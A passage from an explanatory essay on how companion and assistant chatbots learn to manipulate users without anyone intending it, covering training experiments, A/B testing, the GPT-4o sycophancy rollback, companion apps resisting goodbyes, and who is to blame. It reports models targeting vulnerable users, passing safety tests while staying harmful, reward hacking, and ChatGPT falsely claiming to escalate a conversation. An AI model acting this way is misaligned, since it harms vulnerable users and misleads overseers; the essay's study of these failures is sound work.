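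Other users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the last situation, users asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. It had been fairly sycophantic about politics from the start, but its behaviour in the other situations had mostly been unproblematic until a few rounds of training changed it.

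Users of a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Most approved of sound advice, and only some approved of harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the others properly. It could identify the vulnerable users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

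The model learned to pick out vulnerable users even when the notes distinguished them only by a preference for red over blue, and it learned faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another variation, all users sent identical opening messages, so the model could identify vulnerable users only from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with everyone else. Half of the users were vulnerable in these variations, so the results don't show that such faint cues would be enough if only 2% were.

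A company that ran the usual safety tests would often have missed this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models, and the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. This is probably because the test questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour also went badly. In the first, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer.

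In the second, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The filter often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter were only borderline harmful, but training on them still produced a plainly harmful model.

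The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes it also included an explicit plan to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it may not reveal the system's intent, and Williams and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion.

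### How far simulated users can be trusted

The researchers set up the simulation so that users would approve of harmful replies. The booking tool failed every time, and people who took up a risky habit reliably enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does. The 2% figure for how many people might reward harmful replies is also an assumption. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable.

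Google's Gemma 2 models also became more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one small model. Nobody is likely to run a trial with real users, because it would mean giving some of them bad advice about addiction. As partial support, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human approval taught models to mislead the people grading them.

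Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the experiment, where every conversation had a rating. Most people never press a feedback button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. If 2% of users are vulnerable and they give hearts as often as other users, a million messages would yield about a thousand hearts, about twenty of them from vulnerable users. A small app might never collect enough hearts from vulnerable users to learn anything from them, but a company with a billion messages would have about 20,000.

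### Training on real users' hearts

Meta's experiment matters because it used real people. Han and colleagues chose to train on the heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. Then they trained three versions of a Llama model, giving the heart predictor a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety.

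In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell in both.

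The aggressive version also developed an unintended habit of saying goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

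Repeated goodbyes are silly rather than manipulative, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether the warmer tone misled anyone. Still, their result confirms that training on real users' reactions changes a deployed model's behaviour in ways its makers didn't choose. The change depends heavily on the signal used. Training on heart reactions made Meta's model end conversations too readily, whereas Wren's filter, which counted users' returns, had the opposite effect on goodbyes.

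### Competing for an audience

Companies also compete, and they can win customers with false messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's favourite. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

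The researchers then had GPT-4o compare each message with its source to look for harmful content. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. With the second method, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while its posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's. The two exceptions were both versions of Llama on the same task, where disinformation fell, in one case from 7.78% to 5.53%. The increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

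Some of the headline figures look smaller in absolute terms. El and Zou report 14% more deceptive marketing from Llama, a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 products they tested. When they described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

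El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the claim that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. It doesn't show whether real customers would have rewarded the false claims, since they can sometimes check a fact and punish the seller. The increases in harm are small compared with those Williams and colleagues found. This may be because El and Zou didn't set up their audiences to approve of anything harmful.

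### Choosing between finished versions

Selection can lead a system to act on an incentive that it would ignore under training alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it weren't there. They built small tests in which a learner could improve its later results by changing its surroundings. Its training rewarded only immediate results, so it should have ignored this opportunity, and simple learning algorithms did. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. The learners often began to exploit the opportunity, although the measure of performance hadn't changed.

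In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

A/B testing resembles such an outer loop, with product managers deciding which versions to replace. Meta, for example, trained its social characters on scores for single replies but chose between versions by measuring engagement over a week. Choosing versions this way could reward making users dependent, even if the training scores barely did.

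The arithmetic of an A/B test makes this worse when few users are vulnerable. Suppose each version of an app goes to 100,000 people, including 2,000 vulnerable users. Under the old version, 50% of the vulnerable users and 40% of the others return the next day. The new version exploits the vulnerable users and raises their return rate to 80%, but changes nothing for the others.

| | Old version | New version |
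|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who return (of 2,000) | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Other users who return (of 98,000) | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| All users who return (of 100,000) | 40,200 | 40,800 |
| Overall return rate | 40.2% | 40.8% |

To see whether the rise from 40.2% to 40.8% could be luck, an analyst divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups this large. With a pooled return rate of 40.5%, the standard error is the square root of 0.405 × 0.595 × (2/100,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, which gives a result, called z, of about 2.7. If the versions were equal, a difference this large would occur about six times in a thousand. Han and colleagues used the same formula, and their moderate version passed with weaker evidence, a probability of 34 in a thousand.

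A product team that goes by the return rate would therefore release the harmful version, as long as it drove away fewer than 600 of the other users. A small company might not release it, but only because its test had too few users to detect the difference. With 6,700 users in each group, as in the trial of the mental health chatbot Ash, z would be only about 0.7, and the team would have no statistical reason to prefer either version.

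The change would be obvious if the company looked at the vulnerable users separately, since z for that group alone is about 20. But the company would first have to know who those users are, and a jump from 50% to 80% on its usual chart would look like a big success.

### Telling a model what it will be rewarded for

Many deployers write performance goals into their prompts, and a chatbot told that it will be judged on sales might start lying to customers. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this possibility in 13,590 scenarios with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models negotiated, debated, sold products, shared a common fund, rated candidates on a committee and sorted someone's email. The scenarios varied in what the prompt permitted, what reward it promised, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

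Promised rewards made little difference in four of the six tasks. Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply manipulation changed as the stated incentive grew. The average slope was 0.010 in the sales task, where the prompt went from "Your performance is not tracked" to 100 points per sale. It was 0.014 in the debate task, 0.054 in the common fund task and 0.079 in the email task. The slope was 0.250 in the bargaining task, where the incentive was a real penalty for misstating a valuation, which discouraged lying. They conclude that a reward stated in a prompt has no effect unless something in the task depends on it.

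That conclusion goes somewhat further than Zaman and colleagues' data. They count the incentive in the committee task, where the slope was 0.181, as binding, yet they describe it in their appendix as wording with no change to the underlying reward. The averages also leave out differences between models. On the email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had slopes of about 0.2 in response to wording alone, while GPT-5.5 had none. Zaman and colleagues warn that slope sizes aren't directly comparable across tasks.

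Permission mattered much more in some tasks than in others. The email assistant had a hidden instruction to play down a topic such as billing complaints. When the prompt also allowed it to archive or hide such messages, four of the six models suppressed them 25 to 72 percentage points more often than other mail. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not. In the common fund task, Grok 4's rate of exploitation rose from zero when the prompt forbade it to 96% when the prompt allowed it. In the sales task, product quality mattered most, because an honest answer about a defective product loses the sale.

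Forbidding manipulation usually worked, but Llama 3.3 70B still suppressed about a fifth of the important complaints when the prompt told it never to let the topic affect its handling. A model's behaviour in one task also poorly predicts its behaviour in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in the first five tasks was only 0.055, although rankings of just six models are bound to be noisy. A deployer can't assume that a model that is honest when selling will also be honest when a user says goodbye. None of these tasks involved a companion chatbot or measured engagement.

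### Which route matters most

No experiment has compared the three routes in the same product, so any ranking rests on evidence from different settings. Training on users' reactions seems the most likely main source of manipulation that nobody requested. Williams and colleagues trained a model that had mostly behaved well, and within a few rounds it became severely manipulative without any instruction to manipulate. Training also uses far more information than an A/B test, which produces one overall result for a whole version. Training can adjust the model in response to thousands of separate conversations, so the model can learn a trick that works on one user in fifty.

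An A/B test can't create a behaviour that none of the candidates has. But it matters because companies use it to judge whether a new version is good, and a version that has learned to exploit a few people may pass because it exploits them. Prompts seem the weakest route to unintended manipulation. Naming a metric in the prompt had little effect on average, and the wordings with the largest effect permitted the conduct in question, so it is hard for whoever wrote them to claim surprise.

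Training and selection can also happen at different companies. Suppose Wren's owner stopped fine-tuning and switched to whichever developer's model kept the most users in an A/B test. It could still end up with a manipulative chatbot if one of those developers had trained its model on its own users' reactions and that model won the test.

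## What decisions led to manipulative behaviour in real products?

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI trains the model and runs ChatGPT, so the developer and the deployer were teams in the same company. OpenAI has published its own explanations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the same events for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

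### What OpenAI measured and rewarded

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI began measuring its audience in early 2023. It hired an outside company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley says this was controversial, because until then OpenAI had cared about whether its researchers' demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, says the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people may also come back because ChatGPT flatters them.

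Other staff decided what to reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that teams inside the company concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

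OpenAI used users' approval to train the model and considered return visits later, when choosing between finished versions. Nobody reports that it also trained the model on return visits.

### How the update passed its tests

Engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The best performer in an A/B test of these was a version that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI is less specific in its own account. It says that the few users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".

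HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

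OpenAI agrees that the model felt "slightly off" to some testers, but says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The difference matters for blame because, if OpenAI is right, the people who approved the release overrode only a vague unease. According to the employees, a team had already identified the problem by name, though its Slack messages may never have reached whoever made the decision.

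OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, which could have quantified the testers' impression. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022.

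OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and it now calls this "the wrong call". Turley was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the two reporters name the person who gave final approval.

### The rollback and what followed

OpenAI released HH over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes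 the failure to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's public explanations describe the restored version only as more balanced. But OpenAI knew about the flattery when it restored GG, so it chose to accept some sycophancy to keep the improvements in other abilities.

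In May, after the rollback, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of their conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

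OpenAI apparently had tools that could detect such conversations but wasn't using them to do so. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or how much of the harm came from GG in particular.

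In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study in which Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that people mourned the model as they would a dead friend. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's permanent shutdown for 13 February 2026.

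The pressure to raise engagement also continued. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The employees' account doesn't suggest that anyone proposed flattery as a way to reach that goal. But the staff who received it knew what had happened the last time a version did well on return visits, which their colleagues in early 2023 could not have known.

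Companies decide which users to protect. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising less "friend"-like behaviour. The technology writer Mike Elgan points out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that this version may not suggest that it has feelings for the user. He argues that OpenAI could switch off such behaviour for adults too and chooses not to. Once a company forbids a behaviour for some users, allowing it for everyone else is a deliberate choice, though OpenAI could defend that choice by saying that adults are entitled to a friendlier chatbot if they want one.

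Protections don't always work, so Elgan goes too far in suggesting that the company can switch harmful behaviour off at will. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse. Parents are supposed to receive alerts about dangerous chats, yet none arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts.

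### What OpenAI could have known before April 2025

OpenAI had good evidence about emotional use a month before it released HH. On 21 March 2025 it published a study with the MIT Media Lab. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, combined with user surveys, and a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Emotional conversations were rare overall and made up a large share of use for only a small group of heavy users. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, though the trial couldn't show that heavy use was the cause, because lonely people may chat more.

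The researchers warned that averages across the whole platform might not show effects on such a small group. Five weeks later, OpenAI relied on averages from an A/B test to release HH. After the release of GPT-5, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people, which suggests that an A/B test could reveal little about the most vulnerable users.

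The study also led to a suggestion to encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this. According to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. The critics had a point about the evidence, but a reminder to take a break has little downside and doesn't need much evidence to justify it.

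In the same month, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to several senior colleagues and asked them to investigate.

Even outsiders might have noticed that people's use of ChatGPT was changing. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025, in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

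Dai and colleagues then replayed the posts in date order to see when a monitoring system would have detected the change. The system raises an alarm when a topic becomes more than 5% more common than before, and it limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%. The first alarm for therapy came on 29 October 2024, almost six months before HH was released.

This result benefits from hindsight, since Dai and colleagues already knew that therapy was a topic worth watching. The alarm also depended on how well the software could recognise the topic, and it never went off when they used the categories the software had learned by March 2023. Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population. A rise in posts about therapy also isn't evidence of manipulation. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship also described ChatGPT having a positive impact.

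The alarm would therefore have given someone a reason to check how the chatbot treated people who confided in it, but would not have shown that the chatbot flattered them. OpenAI had little need for such an alarm. As Dai and colleagues note, its safety report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, and the company could analyse its own users' conversations. Their result is more useful to regulators and researchers, who have only public data.

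### Replika and OpenAI's model

Some OpenAI employees had worried since 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, about emotional dependence on Replika, an app whose chatbot friends were built on a language model licensed from OpenAI. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on public forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

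Replika had decided what to sell and what to charge for, but staff at OpenAI, which supplied the model, also saw the warning signs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about Replika in memos and on Slack. Some, including Krueger, thought it was risky to let the app use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they wished.

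The two companies eventually stopped working together, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say which one ended the arrangement. In 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule didn't address training chatbots to keep people coming back, which Krueger told the reporters was itself risky. She said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking in 2025, after the harm had become public, but the arguments over Replika show that the concern existed at the time.

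OpenAI's split from Replika didn't make the app safe. When De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps in 2025, 31% of Replika's replies to goodbyes used an emotional tactic. A developer that withdraws its model gives up whatever influence it had over the product.

### Chai's training for retention

Chai Research used GPT-J, which was free for anyone to use, so no supplier was in a position to object to its methods. Chai chose the metric, built the reward model, ran the tests and published the results. Irvine and colleagues wanted to raise retention, which they call the overall metric that commercial companies often aim to optimise.

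Irvine and colleagues used a reward model to choose among four possible chatbot replies, without training the chatbot itself on the reward signal. This made conversations up to 70% longer than with a chatbot that had no reward model. In a thirty-day trial, they compared reward models that predicted different things about the user, and each group consisted of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
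|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people chatting made conversations much longer, but had the smallest effect on whether users were still there a month later. Avoiding replies that users rejected had twice the effect. Companies that want users to come back can therefore choose between signals, and the one that most directly rewards keeping them chatting may not be the best even for business.

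Irvine and colleagues report conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and retention, but not users' wellbeing or dependence on the app. They assume that people who keep chatting are enjoying themselves. Their results don't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, but if it had, the company wouldn't have found out from these measurements. Of the five apps that used emotional tactics in the 2025 test of goodbyes, Chai used them least often. Its system may have changed before that test, but the result is a reason not to assume that the company that pursues retention most openly has the most manipulative product.

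### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

In the same test, 57% of Talkie's replies to a goodbye used an emotional tactic, as did 26.5% of Character.ai's. De Freitas and colleagues exchanged only four pairs of messages with each chatbot before saying goodbye, so the behaviour didn't depend on a long relationship. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

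The most effective tactic in the experiments was to hint that the user would miss something: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received this message sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, versus 16 after a neutral farewell. It worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages people sent after any of the tactics, which undermines Chai's assumption, at least for goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely to avoid offending the chatbot. An engagement metric would count all of these messages as successes.

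Complaints wouldn't necessarily alert a company either. In the experiment where the needy farewell put people off the app (1,137 participants), it also made them more likely to say they would warn others and to hold the company liable. The hint about one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, had none of these effects.

It is not known how the behaviour arose, and De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether designers are aware of it. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that an app which earns money from engagement is "tempted" to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye. He is describing a motive, and the study has no evidence that anyone acted on it.

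Users may have contributed too. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and the researchers chatted with popular ones they picked at random from the screen. If a user had described a character as jealous and possessive, a possessive goodbye might just be the model following that description, although the company still decided to offer and display the character. To find out which explanation fits a particular app, an investigator would need its system prompts, character descriptions, training data and A/B test results, and staff messages about them.

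## Who is to blame when nobody meant to manipulate?

Nobody at Wren's company wanted its chatbot to make users feel guilty, and for the first few months nobody knew that it did. A simple argument suggests that nobody was to blame for those months:

1. People deserve blame for something only if they had control over it and knew, or could have known, what would happen.
2. Nobody at the company controlled or foresaw what the chatbot would learn to say.
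3. So nobody at the company deserves blame for it.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known version of this argument. Normally the person who operates a machine is responsible for what it does, as long as it works as its manufacturer specified. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. This rule doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it is sold, because neither its maker nor its owner can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. He thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them, and also that society can't give up such machines.

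Like the dog, Wren's chatbot picked up a harmful habit because the habit improved a number. Whether the argument works for Wren depends on its second step, which makes one claim about control and another about foresight.

### Did anyone have control?

Unlike the robot dog, which changes its behaviour in the owner's living room, out of its maker's control, Wren's chatbot changes only when the company retrains it. After each retraining, the company can compare what the new version writes with what the old one wrote and decide whether to release it. Engineers can find a reproachful goodbye by reading the chatbot's outputs, even though Matthias is right that they can't open a neural network and read off what it has learned.

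*Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar point about companies in general. The deployer usually decides on the goals, the safeguards, the monitoring and what happens when someone raises an alarm. This is something like the control an owner has over a dangerous dog. It doesn't extend to each thing the model learns, but we blame owners of dangerous dogs without supposing that they chose whom the dog would bite.

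A system that continuously retrains itself on live data would be closer to what Matthias had in mind. But his claim that we can't do without learning machines rests on examples such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. A company could run a companion app without training it on whether users come back the next day.

### Foreseeing the behaviour or only its kind

Another of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Its maker might know that 97% of such elevators run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because it doesn't rule out any particular failure.

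That may be fair to the elevator's maker, but it doesn't help Wren's company. Stranding the executive was a failure by the elevator's own measure, waiting time, whereas Wren's reproachful goodbyes are a success by the company's measure and become more common the better the training works. The company needed to foresee a tendency across thousands of conversations, which statistics can describe well, rather than a freak event in one.

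Someone can be to blame for a harm without having predicted exactly what it would be. If blame required that much foresight, we could rarely blame anyone. A man who throws a bottle off a balcony is to blame if it hits someone, even though he didn't know whom it would hit. So it is not enough of an excuse that nobody could have predicted the sentence "Already? I suppose I'll just wait here", or even that the trouble would show up in goodbyes. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers the same excuse in American negligence law, where developers may plead that a harm was unforeseeable because the path that led to it was new or obscure. Abungu argues that accepting this plea would misplace responsibility. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* takes the excuse more seriously, arguing that some AI errors are so unusual that foreseeability no longer works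 as a test, and that liability should depend instead on why the system failed.

The two papers may be right about different harms, so much depends on how broadly we describe the harm that someone had to foresee. Everyone who releases software foresees that something could go wrong, and that can't be enough to make them blameworthy for whatever does. A better test is whether the harm is the kind that made the choice risky. Rewarding whatever brings users back is risky because pressure and flattery bring people back, and a guilt trip is clearly a form of pressure.

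In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, by contrast, the model learned to say goodbye too often. If this had made a bereaved user feel dismissed, the engineers would have had a fairly good excuse, because training on hearts is risky for a different reason: people give hearts to replies that flatter them.

What people can foresee also depends on when they choose. Wren's data scientist would have had a better excuse in 2020 than after 2024, when Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to manipulate the 2% of users who reward manipulation. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, cited on the Blog of the APA, distinguishes conscious ignorance (what we know we don't know) from opaque ignorance (what we can't yet imagine). A company that knows its filter doesn't detect why users return is consciously ignorant, and it can investigate their reasons.

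*Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and proposes treating developers as knowing whatever their systems could predict. This would be of limited help in cases of unintended manipulation. Chai's reward model, for example, predicted whether a user would keep writing, not whether the user felt guilty. Treating the company as knowing those predictions would establish only that it expected more messages, which it wanted anyway.

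### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone. We still blame him, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Under tracing, a person is to blame for a result they could no longer control if they caused it by an earlier choice, made that choice freely, and could foresee that it might lead to that kind of result.

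In Wren's case, the obvious place to look for blame is the meeting where the data scientist proposed keeping only conversations after which the user came back. She could instead have asked users whether a conversation had helped them, or kept the filter and had someone read a sample of the conversations that passed it.

Tracing often leads back to a choice that looked innocent at the time. Everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving, but the data scientist may have known only that other companies used the same sort of filter. If she had no reason to suspect the filter, she has as good an excuse as anyone.

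However, the company retrained the chatbot twenty times and decided to release it each time, while the evidence became easier to find. In the first round, 5% of the goodbyes were reproachful, so someone who read ten at random had a 60% chance of seeing none (0.95 to the power of ten). By the end, about 46% were, and that chance had fallen to about one in 500. Whoever approved the last release without reading any goodbyes has a much weaker excuse than the data scientist who picked the filter.

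This reasoning supports less blame when the harm falls on only a few people. If a model misbehaves with 2% of its users, someone would have to read about 150 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and might well take it for a fluke.

### When an unplanned effect becomes a choice

A company that never thought about the risk may have been negligent if a reasonable person in its position would have noticed the risk and guarded against it. Some philosophers doubt that negligence deserves blame, since a person who doesn't notice a risk hasn't chosen to ignore it. The usual reply is that what we fail to notice can show how little we care. For example, a company that tracks retention to a tenth of a percentage point but never reads the conversations in which users say goodbye shows that it pays more attention to whether users stay than to how it keeps them.

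*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns readers to be suspicious of developers who claim they can accurately predict their systems' benefits but find the harms impossible to predict. If Wren's company forecast how much subscription income its filter would bring in, it had already thought about how the filter would change people's behaviour.

Recklessness requires more, because a reckless person knows about a risk and takes it without a good enough reason. If the data scientist had written in a memo that the filter might favour clinginess, and the company had gone ahead without checking, it could no longer say that the problem hadn't occurred to anyone.

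People can also deliberately avoid finding out. If the head of product tells the support team to stop labelling complaints about the chatbot's tone, because labelled complaints would have to go to the lawyers, she is wilfully blind. She doesn't strictly know that users feel guilty, but only because she has arranged not to. She seems no less to blame than someone who knows. A company that never set up a way to read complaints is harder to judge from the outside, because it could have overlooked the need for one or chosen not to know.

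After forty complaints, the head of product knows that Wren makes users feel guilty. If she also knows that the 2.5-point rise in the return rate would disappear without the guilt, and keeps the version for the sake of that rise, she is using guilt as a means, which is very close to intending it. She might still say that she only wants users to return and regrets the guilt. But her position differs from that of a factory owner who pollutes a river, whose profits don't depend on killing fish and who would be delighted if the river stayed clean.

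Some companies tolerate a bad behaviour to keep something else they want. OpenAI went back to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, reportedly to keep its other improvements. The flattery was a side effect, because those improvements didn't depend on it. Going back to that version was still a choice, but a less serious one than keeping a version because flattery works.

Wren's company could also delete the reproachful goodbyes and keep training with the same filter. The filter would then let through the next behaviour that brings people back for a bad reason, perhaps a hint that the user is about to miss something. The company might reasonably keep counting returns, since people also leave products that are no good. But it couldn't claim to be surprised a second time, because it now knows what happens when it trains on that count without reading any of the conversations.

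### Many hands

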